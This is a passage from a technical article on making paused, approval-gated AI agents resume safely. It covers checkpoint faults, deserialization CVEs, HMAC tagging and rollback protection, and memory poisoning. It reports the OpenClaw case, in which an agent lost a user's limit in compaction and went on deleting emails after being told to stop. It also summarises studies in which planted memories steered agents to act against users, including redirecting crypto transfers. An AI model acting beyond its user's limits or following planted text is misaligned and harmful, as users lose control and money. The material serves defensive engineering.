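CrewAI's fault is hard to detect from inside the framework. In Khan's test, CrewAI saved a checkpoint after one method finished, and then the next method failed. After the restore, the first method ran again. The counter in CrewAI's state still ended at 11, as in a correct run, because CrewAI had rebuilt the state from its initial values. Only the count kept outside CrewAI showed that the method's effect had happened twice. If the method had paid Harlow Print, the company would have paid twice and its agent's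 records would have shown nothing wrong.

LlamaIndex behaved as documented. A developer can avoid the repetition by putting the request and the handling of the answer in separate steps, and when Khan tested this arrangement, the earlier step ran only once. The pydantic-graph failure caused no duplicates, but only because the run couldn't continue. When Khan killed the process between two steps, pydantic-graph resumed correctly.

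Khan also found a fault in how LangGraph handles forks. Khan answered a stored question with a yes and then, from the same checkpoint, with a no, but the second run still followed the yes. This happened in all 80 runs with live Claude models and in the tests without a model. Someone who returns a run to the approval step to reject the payment could therefore see it approved again. In other tests, LangGraph stored invalid state and allowed several processes to use one answer at the same time.

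These results apply to releases that Khan installed in July 2026, and LangChain's documentation already describes features that need LangGraph 1.2.12. Behavior can improve or worsen between releases. LangGraph 1.1, for example, had two reported faults that repeated work after a pause, and both were gone by 1.2.9. Khan also withdrew an early finding about CrewAI when the same test gave a different result in a second installation. The study doesn't estimate how often production agents run into these faults, but it shows that a developer can't rely on the word "checkpoint", or on a sentence in the documentation, to know what will repeat.

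### The case for a durable-execution engine

Companies that offer durable-execution engines argue that checkpoints aren't enough. Van Dongen (2026), in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, estimates that checkpoints leave 80% of the hard work to the developer, but gives no measurement to support the figure. The article appeared on the blog of Restate, which makes such an engine, and ends by recommending Restate. Its technical arguments can be checked separately from Restate's commercial interest.

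A tool might call an outside service, send an email and then write to a database. If the process dies after the email, resuming from a checkpoint saved before the tool started runs the whole tool again, including the email. An engine that records each action can continue with the database write, but if the developer puts all three actions in one activity, the engine will also start again from the first. LangGraph's tasks should give the same protection as recording each action, but in Khan's crash tests LangGraph 1.2.9 repeated completed tasks whose results were already in storage.

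Khan also ran the same kind of workflow on DBOS, a durable-execution engine that works inside an application, and killed the process while it waited for a decision. A new process recovered the run, the earlier effect happened only once, and DBOS passed every other test in the comparison. This is better evidence than a vendor's blog, partly because the result goes against Khan's interest. Khan distributes REMIT, a package that repairs some of these faults in LangGraph without replacing it. DBOS took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to process an answer, but that hardly matters after a 64-hour wait.

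Van Dongen's most useful point is that a checkpoint library can't detect the failure of the agent's process, because it runs inside that process and stops with it. If the server fails at 09:01 on Monday, after Keller has approved the payment, something else must find the unfinished run and restart it. Temporal's service has this built in. With a library, the developer has to add a scheduled job that looks for answered requests with no recorded result.

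For an agent that reads documents, asks for approval once and pays once, a snapshot framework is a reasonable choice if the developer isolates the approval step, uses an idempotency key and adds that scheduled job. An engine is worth the extra work when a run has many effects before or after the approval, because each effect adds another action that a crash could repeat.

### When the program changes during the wait

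While a run waits over a weekend, a developer may add a step, change a tool, edit the prompt or switch models. If someone adds a fraud check on Saturday between reading the invoice and asking for approval, history replay on Monday reaches a call that isn't in the history, and the run stops with an error. In a similar example from Microsoft, a developer adds a notification between two existing calls, to be sent only if the first call returned true. Runs that have already passed that point with a true result then fail on replay. Changing a result's type, such as from true-or-false to text, can also break replay, because the history still contains the old type.

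A snapshot framework may continue the run without any error. According to LangChain, LangGraph resumes by loading the saved state and calling the waiting step by name. If the developer has renamed or removed `ask_approval`, the run cannot continue. But if the step is still there, the run continues from it. The fraud check that the company added two days before comes earlier in the program, so it never runs and the payment goes out without it.

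Neither method detects a recorded result whose meaning has changed. Van Dongen describes a fraud tool that scores transactions from 0 to 10, and a new version that scores them from 0 to 100. A 10 from the old tool means the transaction is highly suspicious, but an agent that resumes under the new description reads it as safe. The pending call can also be misread. If Friday's `pay_invoice` took an amount in dollars and Monday's takes cents, a saved value of 4200 pays $42 instead of $4,200. To detect such changes, the program can save a digest of each tool's definition and code version with the pending call, then compare it with the current one on resuming.

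A new prompt or model affects whatever the agent does next, such as writing to the supplier, because the agent processes Friday's conversation with the new model or instructions. Outputs that the program has already recorded stay the same. The program should make the payment directly from the saved call, without having a model generate the call again. If the settings refer only to the "latest" model version, even the old code will call the new model, so the saved state should include the exact model version and a digest of the prompt.

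The simplest way to handle a planned update is to postpone it until all waiting runs have finished, an option described in Microsoft's *Zero-downtime deployment for Durable Functions*. That's practical when one invoice is waiting on a Friday evening, but not for a company that always has approvals open. Such a company has to finish each run on the old version, migrate the run's state, or restart the run and ask for approval again.

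**Finishing on the old version.** Temporal lets developers mark a workflow as "pinned", which keeps each run on the version where it started, or "auto-upgrade", which moves runs to new versions as they come out. The feature became generally available in March 2026 (Chavis, 2026, *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New*). Pinning suits an approval pause because the same code requests the approval and acts on the answer. With pinning, though, the company has to keep old workers running until the last approver replies. Temporal's *Worker Versioning* recommends auto-upgrade when runs may outlast the old versions.

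Pinning also keeps old bugs in place. If Saturday's update fixed a security hole in the payment code, a run pinned to Friday's version would still make the payment with the vulnerable code. Temporal can move a pinned run to another version, and Temporal's *Roll out and pin Workflows* describes combining this with a reset to an earlier event. For the invoice, the developer should reset to a point before the notice to Keller, so that the new version sends her a new request.

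**Migrating the state.** In a replay system, the developer can keep old and new paths in the same code and have each run follow the path for its version. Microsoft's engine attaches a permanent version to every run for this purpose. These paths accumulate when runs last for months. Temporal's *Develop code that durably executes* explains how to test new code against a history exported from a real run. Testing against the invoice run's history on Saturday would reveal the fraud-check problem before Monday, but not the change from dollars to cents, because that change leaves the sequence of commands the same.

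In a snapshot system, the developer converts the saved fields. LangChain's *Managing State Schema Changes Across LangSmith Deployment Versions* recommends giving each new field a default value and writing code to convert old formats, such as a date stored as a list of numbers. It classes removing a field as safe because the framework ignores the old data. The run won't crash, but it would lose its spending limit if the removed field contained the maximum that the purchase order allowed. Defaults need the same care. For example, a new field called `fraud_checked` should never default to true.

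Temporal's Continue-as-New feature offers a cleaner point for migration, because it lets a workflow end one history and begin another with only the state it needs. Temporal recommends this point for upgrading AI agents that run for weeks. In an approval workflow, the upgrade should come before the request or after the payment. If it came between the two, Keller's answer could be handled by a different version of the program from the one that described the payment to her.

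**Restarting with a new approval** means the company cancels the paused run, withdraws the open request and processes the invoice again on the new version. This takes more of Keller's time, but nobody has to decide whether her old answer covers the new program. It works well for the invoice agent, whose earlier steps only read documents. If the run had already paid a deposit or emailed the supplier, the new run would need a record of those actions.

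### Choosing a method

Any change to the approved call, or to what it will do, needs a new approval, even if the framework can resume the run without an error.

| Situation | How to continue | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier steps only read, and one effect follows the approval | Snapshot | The approval has its own step, and the model call is in an earlier one |
| Several effects before or after the approval | History replay | Each effect and each model call is a separate activity |
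| The program changed, but the old version is safe to run | Finish on the old version | Old workers stay available until the last answer arrives |
| Only the format of the saved state changed | Migrate | The converted call matches exactly what the approver saw |
| A tool's meaning, the approval rules or an earlier check changed | Restart with a new approval | The new run has a record of any earlier effects |
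| The old version has a security fault | Restart with a new approval | The old run can no longer accept an answer |

### A kill-and-resume test

A developer can adapt Khan's method to find out what a particular agent repeats:

1. Replace the model with a stand-in that returns fixed outputs and counts its calls. Use a test bank and a test mailbox that keep their own records outside the framework.
2. Run the invoice once without a crash, answer the approval request, and list every point at which the program saves its state.
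3. Run it again for each save on the list, and kill the process from outside just after that save. Raising an error inside the program isn't enough. In one of Khan's tests, LangGraph kept a finished parallel step when it retried in the same process but repeated the step after the process died.
4. Resume in a new process. Note whether the system restarted the run by itself or needed someone to notice the failure.
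5. Add three more kills: during the wait, after the answer arrives but before the payment, and after the bank accepts the payment but before the program saves the result.
6. Pause one more run, install a version with an additional check before the approval step, and then answer.

For the first five steps, the bank should have one payment of $4,200 to the account ending in 0417, and Harlow Print should have one email. A second payment after the last kill in step 5 means the idempotency key is missing or has changed. The stand-in model should have produced the payment proposal only once, unless the crash came before the program saved it. In the final step, the run should either finish on the old version or stop and request a new approval. If it pays on the new version without the added check, the program isn't comparing versions when it resumes. The test should be run again before every framework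 upgrade.

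## Protecting stored state from alteration and rollback

The agent resumes correctly only if Monday's process reads what Friday's process wrote. Over the weekend, anyone with write access to the state store could change the saved payment, swap in another run's state or restore an earlier copy. A program can detect all three, but the order of its checks matters because loading an altered checkpoint can itself be dangerous.

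### Loading without running hidden code

To store state, a program serializes it, which means turning the objects in memory into bytes. Deserialization turns the bytes back into objects. A plain format such as ordinary JSON can hold only text, numbers, true-or-false values, empty values, lists and named fields. Richer formats can also name a type of object, such as a date or a chat message, and the program then runs code to rebuild that object when it loads the bytes. If the program accepts any type, whoever writes the bytes can choose code to run on the company's server. Python's pickle format has this weakness by design.

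Three security advisories describe this kind of flaw in LangGraph's checkpoint library. Each has a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

In CVE-2025-64439, the langgraph-checkpoint library switched to an older storage mode, called "json", when its usual format couldn't encode a value. Despite its name, this mode could rebuild Python objects as well as plain data. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Langgraph-Checkpoint package*, an attacker first had to get the application to save a payload in this mode. The advisory doesn't list write access to the database as a condition. This matters for agents because their checkpoints contain text from outsiders, such as invoices. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-64439* describes a fix that restricts the older mode to types on an approved list and deprecates saving in it.

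CVE-2026-27794 affected LangGraph's cache, which can store the results of steps for reuse. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2574* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, explains that the library could fall back to pickle for cached values. An attacker needed write access to the cache, and the developer had to have enabled caching, which is off by default. The fix disables the pickle fallback by default.

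An attacker who could change checkpoints in storage could use CVE-2026-48775 to run code in the program that loads them, and so reach that program's secrets and other systems. According to the advisory, reproduced in TuxCare's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026), such access to storage is usually a serious incident already, and there is no evidence that anyone has used the flaw. The fix restricts how the loader can rebuild an object.

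The versions and scores below come from the entry above and two others, OSV's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) and OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026).

| Advisory | What had to be true first | Affected versions of `langgraph-checkpoint` | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-64439 | An attacker could make the application save data in the older mode | 2.1.2 and earlier | 3.0.0 | 7.4, high |
| CVE-2026-27794 | Caching was on, and an attacker could write to the cache | Before 4.0.0 | 4.0.0 | 6.6, medium |
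| CVE-2026-48775 | An attacker could change stored checkpoints | 4.1.0 and earlier | 4.1.1 | 6.8, medium |

The first score uses a newer version of the severity scale than the other two, so it isn't directly comparable to them. Version 4.1.1 includes all three fixes.

Upgrading removes these three flaws, but they all arose because stored bytes could influence which code the loader ran. A developer can avoid such flaws by saving plain data wherever possible, such as an amount as a whole number of cents and a date as text. If the state needs richer types, the loader should accept only those on a fixed list. The program should also check the data against a schema, which describes the permitted fields and values, when it writes the state and when it reads it.

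LangGraph has a closed list of types, but a developer has to turn on strict mode to enforce it. According to GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), which covers a fourth flaw of this kind, the loader by default rebuilds types outside the list and only logs a warning. With `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` set to true, it rebuilds only a small built-in set, such as dates and decimal numbers, plus the types that the developer's program declares for its state. Even in strict mode, LangGraph may skip the list with a warning if a storage component doesn't support it, and a developer's own loading function can bypass it.

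### Checking the data against a schema

For the pending payment, a schema might require a positive whole number of cents, a three-letter currency code and an account number in the bank's format, with no extra fields. Frameworks don't always enforce declared schemas. Khan declared a field in LangGraph 1.2.9 as a list of text strings, then ran a step that added an empty value to the list. LangGraph stored the invalid list without an error, whether checkpoints were kept in memory, SQLite or PostgreSQL.

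If that step was the last one, LangGraph kept returning the bad value without an error. If another step followed, an error appeared one step later, but the bad checkpoint was already in storage, and further attempts to read the run's state failed. Khan found the problem in all five releases tested, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9. In 40 runs with live Claude models, Khan also submitted a corrupt checkpoint through LangGraph's storage interface. LangGraph accepted it every time and failed only at the next read. For the invoice run, the next read could be on Monday, after Keller has approved the payment.

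Khan altered the copy of the state that the application keeps, and AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 rejected it on loading. This is evidence that AutoGen checks state when reading it, whereas LangGraph's fault was a missing check on writing, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

An agent needs to check its saved state both when writing it and when reading it. The check on writing catches the program's own mistakes on Friday, before anyone sends Keller a request. In Cloudflare's agent framework, for example, the developer's validation function can reject a client's change before the framework stores it. The check on reading catches later damage and differences between software versions. After the fix for CVE-2026-48775, for example, some checkpoints from before October 2025 load as plain fields instead of the type the program expects.

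But a schema check can't detect that someone has replaced the account ending in 0417 with another real account, because every field still has the right format.

### Proving that the program wrote the data

The program could store a digest of the checkpoint alongside it and check on Monday that the two still match. This would detect corruption from a failing disk, but anyone who can change the account number can also replace the digest, because computing a new one requires no secret.

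A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key. The program computes a short tag from the key *K* and the data *m*, and stores it with the checkpoint. On Monday it computes the tag again and refuses the data if the two tags differ. Without the key, nobody can feasibly make a valid tag for data that the program never tagged, even after seeing many valid examples. The most common construction, HMAC, uses an ordinary hash function *H* twice:

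HMAC(*K*, *m*) = *H*((*K* ⊕ opad) ‖ *H*((*K* ⊕ ipad) ‖ *m*))

Here ‖ joins two byte strings, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and opad and ipad are fixed constants. The key is padded to the hash function's block size. Developers should use a standard HMAC library instead of hashing the key and data together themselves. With some hash functions, including SHA-256, the simpler method lets an attacker add to the data and still produce a valid tag.

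Any process that can verify a MAC tag can also create one. Digital signatures use a private key to sign and a public key to verify, so a company can let many servers verify checkpoints while only one service signs them.

Authenticated encryption encrypts the data and creates a tag in the same operation. The tag can also cover associated data, which stays readable, and any change to that data invalidates the tag. The run's identifier belongs in the associated data because the database needs it to find the record. AES-GCM, a widely used form, requires a different number, called a nonce, for every message encrypted under the same key. Repeating a nonce can expose the data and allow forgeries.

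Authenticated encryption suits the invoice run because its state contains bank details. Encryption without authentication isn't enough, since some methods let an attacker change the encrypted data undetected. LangChain offers AES encryption of checkpoint data for its agent server, and LangGraph has a separate encrypting serializer. Before relying on either, a developer should confirm that it detects both altered data and data from one run appearing in another run's record.

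### A tag for the invoice checkpoint

Suppose a hosting company runs the invoice agent for many businesses, its tenants, and Keller's company is tenant 31. At 17:00 on Friday, the program prepares this record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Format version | 1 |
| Tenant | 31 |
| Run | 8802 |
| Sequence number | 7 |
| State | Messages, plan and the pending call to pay $4,200 to the account ending in 0417 |

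The program turns all five fields into one string of bytes and computes the tag over that string. The string has to be canonical, meaning the same data always produce the same bytes. JSON doesn't fix the order of fields or the spacing, and some databases rearrange both. The tag check would then fail even though nobody had changed the data. To prevent this, the program can sort the fields and remove the spaces before computing the tag or, more simply, store the exact bytes that the tag covers.

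The string also has to show where each field ends. If the program just joined the numbers, tenant 31 with run 8802 would produce the same digits as tenant 3 with run 18802.

On Monday, the program should check the record in this order:

1. Get the expected tenant from Keller's login and the expected run from the resume request.
2. Fetch the record and check the tag on the stored bytes.
3. Parse the bytes as plain data, and compare the tenant and run with the expected ones.
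4. Check the schema, then rebuild the state.

The comparison in step 3 is necessary because a record from another run also has a valid tag. The tag check comes before parsing so that altered bytes never reach the deserializer. The table shows what these steps detect.

| Change in the state store | Result on Monday | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| A different account replaces the one ending in 0417 | The tag doesn't match | Yes |
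| Someone removes the spending limit from the state | The tag doesn't match | Yes |
| Run 8803's record replaces run 8802's | The tag is valid, but the run is wrong | Yes |
| Another tenant's record replaces this one | The tag is valid, but the tenant is wrong | Yes |
| Someone relabels checkpoint 6 as checkpoint 7 | The tag doesn't match | Yes |
| Checkpoint 6 returns in place of checkpoint 7, with its original number and tag | Everything matches | No |
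| Someone deletes checkpoint 7, so that checkpoint 6 is the newest | Everything matches | No |

If the framework stores a checkpoint as several records, a separate tag on each one would let someone combine an old pending call with current messages. A single tag should therefore cover a list of all the parts and their digests. The list should include the invoice PDF and any other file the run relies on.

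A valid tag shows only that the program saved these bytes, so harmful text the agent read before the save also gets a valid tag.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

The invoice agent reads documents from outsiders and may run code in its sandbox. If it could also read the key, an attacker who took control of it through a malicious document could forge a checkpoint with a valid tag. The key should therefore stay out of the sandbox, the prompt and the saved state.

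A separate sealing service offers the best protection. The program that manages the run sends the state to the service, which returns a tag without revealing the key. Hiding the key achieves little if the service tags whatever it receives, so the service should verify which program is calling, fill in the tenant and run identifiers itself, and accept only the next sequence number for that run. The agent should not be able to call the service.

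Many products use a simpler arrangement. In LangGraph's basic encryption, for example, developers put the key in an environment variable, `LANGGRAPH_AES_KEY`. All code in the same process can usually read that variable, including any malicious code that runs when a checkpoint is deserialized. An attacker who obtained the key this way could forge every later checkpoint, which is another reason to check the tag before deserializing anything.

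Long waits also complicate key changes, because saved state may still carry tags made with the old key. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and *Multi-round-trip requests*, a guide to its Python toolkit, describes a way to change keys in stages. The company running the servers first sets every server to accept tags made with the new key, while still making tags with the old one. It then starts making tags with the new key and uses the old key only to check existing tags. It retires the old key once everything tagged with it has expired.

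The last stage can take days when a run is waiting for approval. If the company deleted Friday's key on Saturday, the program that resumes the run on Monday would reject a genuine checkpoint. But if the key has leaked, the company can't wait, because a valid tag under that key no longer proves that a checkpoint is genuine. It should cancel the paused runs and ask for approval again. Using a separate key for each tenant limits how many runs a leak affects, and LangChain's agent server supports this through custom encryption.

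### Recognizing an old checkpoint

Suppose Keller refuses the payment on Monday, and the program records her refusal in checkpoint 8. If someone deletes that checkpoint, or a technician restores Sunday's database backup, checkpoint 7 becomes the newest again. Its tag is valid and its tenant and run are correct, so the program treats the run as still waiting for an answer. A similar rollback could make a used approval look unused.

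The program needs to get the number of the run's latest checkpoint from outside the state store. More checks on checkpoint 7 won't help, because it was the latest when the program wrote it. The program can keep a separate record of the latest checkpoint's sequence number and digest, and refuse to resume from any other checkpoint.

A hash chain extends this protection to the whole history. Each checkpoint includes the digest of the one before it, so that *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *m*ₙ), where *m*ₙ is the new checkpoint's data. The latest digest, called the head, depends on every checkpoint. The head has to be stored elsewhere too, because if someone removes the last of eight checkpoints, the first seven still form a valid chain.

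*Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) developed this approach for small protected programs on computers whose operating system an attacker might control. Memoir keeps a program's state on an ordinary disk and a digest of its request history in a security chip. After a restart, the program compares the two. If the computer crashed after updating the chip but before saving the new state, the chip is one request ahead of the disk. Memoir then repeats that request from the saved state, using the chip's digest to confirm that it is the same request. This works because the programs are deterministic. Repeating a model call can produce a different output, so an agent would first have to save the output of each call.

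Security chips are slow to write to and wear out with frequent use. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) instead keeps the counter in the memory of several machines. To tolerate *f* machines controlled by attackers and *u* others that are unreachable, ROTE uses *f* + 2*u* + 1 machines and requires *f* + *u* + 1 of them to take part in every update and lookup. Any two groups of that size have at least *f* + 1 machines in common, so at least one honest machine in each lookup has recorded the last update. If *f* and *u* are both 1, the system has four machines and needs three to respond.

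The invoice agent saves only a few checkpoints per run, so one row in a separate database is enough. The database needs its own credentials and, ideally, its own administrator, because someone who can change both stores can roll both back. To save checkpoint 8, the program should:

1. Write checkpoint 8 to the state store.
2. Update the latest-version record from 7 to 8, with the new digest, provided that it still contains 7.
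3. Only then notify anyone or take the next action.

If the program crashes after the first step, the record still contains 7. The program resumes from checkpoint 7, ignores the unfinished save and repeats the work in between. If that work included a payment, the program still needs an idempotency key to avoid paying twice. Updating the record first would be worse, because a crash could leave it pointing to a checkpoint that doesn't exist, and the program would reject the only copy it had.

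The main drawback of this protection is that it can block a legitimate recovery. If the separate database loses its row for run 8802, the program can't check whether checkpoint 7 is the latest. ROTE has the same problem if too many of its machines lose their memory at once. The company may also have to restore the state store from a backup after a disk failure, which leaves every checkpoint older than its latest-version record.

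In these cases, the program shouldn't accept the newest checkpoint it can find, since an attacker could then defeat the protection by deleting the record. For the invoice, a person can check the accounts and the bank, cancel the run and start again with a new approval, which may take a few minutes. For a run with weeks of work behind it, the company should keep copies of the record on several machines and have a written procedure for approving an exception. The agent must not be able to use that procedure.

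To roll back to checkpoint 7 deliberately, the program should copy that checkpoint's contents into a new checkpoint 9 rather than set the counter back to 7. The history then shows the rollback, and the old approval request doesn't become current again.

### When the client holds the state

Some services send the saved state to the client, which returns it with the answer. The MCP version dated 28 July 2026 works this way. If a tool needs confirmation, the server ends the call and returns a question and a token called `requestState`. The client later repeats the call with the answer and the token, and any server in the group can continue the work without having stored anything. But the client can also change the token or send it with a different request.

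The Model Context Protocol specification's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat the token as attacker-controlled input. If the token affects authorization, access to resources or business logic, the server must protect its integrity, for example with HMAC or authenticated encryption, and must reject it if the integrity check fails. A server may omit this protection only if tampering could cause nothing worse than a failed request.

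The specification also recommends that the protected part contain the user's identity, a short expiry and a digest of the original request. These limit where and when someone can use the token, but they don't prevent a second use.

Model Context Protocol's (2026) blog post about the release candidate gives an example token that contains a step number and three file names in Base64, which anyone can decode. A server that accepted such a token without a tag couldn't check whether the step and the files were the ones it had sent. In *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, Körbächer (2026) warns that the server could then treat a deletion as already approved by the user. Körbächer also notes that a client may copy tokens into logs and conversation records, so sensitive contents need encryption.

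The main server class in MCP's Python toolkit protects tokens automatically. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, it uses AES-256-GCM and checks the expiry, the service's name, the tool, a digest of the arguments and, if the service authenticates its users, the user. Every failure produces the same error message, so a client can't tell which check failed, but the server logs the reason. Developers who use the low-level server have to turn on this protection themselves.

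The default settings don't suit a weekend approval. A token expires after 600 seconds (10 minutes), but the invoice waits 64 hours. The default key also disappears when the process ends, so a restart on Saturday would invalidate the token even if it hadn't expired. A developer can set a longer expiry and give all the servers a shared key, but the token then stays valid for days, and the server can't cancel it because it keeps no record of the token.

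Körbächer describes an alternative in which the token contains only a reference to state stored on the server. This is usually better for approvals that take days, because the server can cancel the request or check the latest-version record before continuing. The reference still needs a tag and a check on the user, since having it shouldn't be enough to resume a payment.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, leaves more to the developer. The example in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* writes the paused run to an ordinary JSON file and later loads it without checking whether the file has changed. The file contains pending calls and approval decisions, including any decision to approve every call to a tool for the rest of the run. Someone who could edit the file might therefore change both the payment and the record of what Keller had allowed.

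*Human-in-the-loop* advises developers to keep secrets out of the application data saved in the file. It doesn't call for a tag or signature, so the developer should add one before the state leaves the program. One option adds the key for OpenAI's tracing service to the saved state, and it should stay off unless the resumed run needs that key. Another replaces the application data when the state is loaded, but it doesn't remove the original data from already saved copies.

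### Tests for altered and outdated state

These tests need a test bank, a copy of the state store and two paused runs for different invoices. Before changing anything, restart every server, replace the key using the normal procedure and resume an untouched copy of one run. It should succeed, because a program that rejected everything would pass all the other tests. Then start each test from a fresh copy:

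1. **Flip one byte.** Do this in the state, the tag and the readable run identifier, one at a time. The program should refuse the record before deserializing it, and the log should show a failed tag check. An error from the deserializer means that the checks are in the wrong order.
2. **Swap the two runs' states.** Move each record together with its tag. Test two runs from the same tenant, then two from different tenants. If the program resumes with the other run's invoice, either the tag doesn't cover the run and tenant or the program doesn't compare them with the request.
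3. **Restore an old copy.** Put checkpoint 6 back in place of checkpoint 7, with its original tag. In a second test, refuse the payment and then restore the whole state store from a backup made before the refusal. If either run continues, the program isn't consulting the latest-version record, or that record went back along with the state.
4. **Delete the latest-version record.** The program should stop and alert an operator, who can follow the recovery procedure.
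5. **Save an invalid value.** Have the program try to store a payment with an empty account number. The write should fail on Friday, before Keller receives a request.
6. **Misuse a client's token.** Return it after it has expired, from another user's login and with a different amount. The client should get the same error each time, with a different reason in the server's log.

The test bank should receive no payment in any of these six tests.

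## Checking saved context, plans and memory for planted text

A checkpoint can pass every check for tampering and still contain false information. Suppose a fraudster posing as Harlow Print emails the company on Thursday to announce a new bank account, ending in 8836. The agent reads the email on Friday while it processes invoice 2291, and the program saves the email with the rest of the conversation. The checkpoint's tag is still valid on Monday, even though the new account belongs to the fraudster.

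Planted text can also arrive during the wait. If runs share a memory, another run might read the email on Saturday and store "Harlow Print now uses the account ending in 8836" as a fact. The resumed run finds that entry when it looks up the supplier on Monday. If the program executes the saved call directly, the money still goes to the account ending in 0417. But any call the model proposes after the pause may use the false account number.

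### Who can write to each part

| Part of the saved state | Who can put text in it | How long the text lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Message history | The user, the model, and anyone whose email, document or web page a tool returns | Until the run ends or a summary replaces it |
| Plan | The model, influenced by everything it has read | Until the model revises it or the run ends |
| Long-term memory | Every run that shares the store and, in some products, every user | Until someone deletes it, across any number of runs |

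In the message history, the program can usually tell a user's message from a tool result. A plan mixes information from both, so a step such as "pay the new account" looks the same whether the model got the account from the vendor database or from Thursday's email. Long-term memory is the most exposed, because one false entry can mislead the agent in runs where it never read the email. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit, and that existing defenses against planted instructions don't cover attacks on memory.

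### Experiments with planted memories

An attacker may not need access to the memory store. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested MINJA, an attack carried out by an ordinary user who only sends requests. They assumed that all users share one memory and that the agent retrieves similar past requests as examples. The attacker's requests led the agent to record a false link, such as that one patient's data was filed under another patient's number. When someone later asked about the first patient, the agent retrieved those entries from memory and looked up the second patient instead.

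The researchers tried this on agents for medical records, online shopping and exam questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts planted a false record, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim went wrong in the way the attacker intended. On one medical database, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless requests rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% in the two other settings tested.

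These agents had no check on whose records they could retrieve. Giving each user a separate memory would prevent this attack unless the attacker took over someone's account. Screening requests worked less well. When Dong and colleagues asked a model to flag anything risky, it caught 123 of 135 attack requests on that medical database but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. On the shopping agent, it caught only 53 of 135 attack requests.

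Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, studied agents that handle cryptocurrency. ElizaOS, an open-source framework for such agents, kept one conversation history for all users and platforms. The researchers planted a false record through Discord. When a user on X later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the test currency to the researchers' address instead.

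They also built a benchmark of 135 multi-step tasks and put false memories directly into the agent's context, which assumes that an attacker has already got the text into storage. On the most advanced model, instructions planted in tool results almost never worked, but false memories worked 55.1% of the time. Warnings in the agent's instructions protected much less against false memories than against text planted in tool results. Training a smaller model to resist such attacks cut their success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%, but the researchers tested this only on single-step tasks.

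Both studies used models that are now old. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. The attacker controls a single tool result and can't edit the memory, the user's requests or later tool results. The agent then performs ordinary tasks, each in a new conversation, so the planted text can reach it only through memory. The researchers also had another model reword the text to suit each memory system.

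| Memory system | Runs that stored the planted text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that acted on it | Later tasks that acted on it, reworded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Graphiti did best with the reworded text because its search, which returns short facts about how things are related, often left the planted text out. It didn't detect the attack and stored the text almost every time, so a change to the search could remove that protection.

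The planted text also spread. An agent that acted on it could save a record of what it had done, creating new entries with the same content, so deleting the original entry may not be enough. In a harder test, the researchers first filled the memory with about 48 ordinary conversations and mixed tasks from several areas. The share of later tasks affected fell to 5.3% or less, and to zero for Letta, but 45% of runs with Memora still had at least one affected task.

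A filter could inspect each entry before the agent saves it, but *MemPoison* (2026) found that such filters are much less effective against attacks subtler than a plainly corrupted entry. For example, two entries may be harmful only in combination, or an entry may have no effect until a particular request comes in.

### Limits that disappear in a summary

Saved context can also lose text. Models can process only a limited amount at once, so when a conversation gets too long, many agents replace the earlier part with a model-written summary, a process developers call compaction. The summary usually includes enough for the agent to continue the task, but it may omit a limit the user set, such as "don't write to the supplier until I've seen the letter".

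In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported such a loss with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue describes asking the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete and adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. It kept deleting them after Yue told it by phone to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer.

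Yue blamed the compaction, but nobody has published an independent investigation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and wasn't sure she had found them all.

A controlled experiment shows that compaction can cause this kind of failure. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a similar inbox and instruction, along with the compaction prompt from the incident. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions, including 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with deletions to 13.

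Estimates of how often summaries lose limits vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted limits into long conversations, most of which were made by joining shorter ones on similar topics, and found that summaries kept 17% of the limits on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept about 81% of 269 limits. The second figure is probably closer to normal use. But those summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what not to do roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A developer can work out from the finished code what the agent was told to build, but not that it was supposed to ask first.

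The danger in shortening the conversation is that the summary may leave out the user's limits. In tests for *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never exceeded their authority when the summary kept those limits, but did so in 87% of cases when the researchers removed them. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes how an attacker can also plant text that makes a summary more likely to leave out a legitimate limit.

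### When a summary passes for the user

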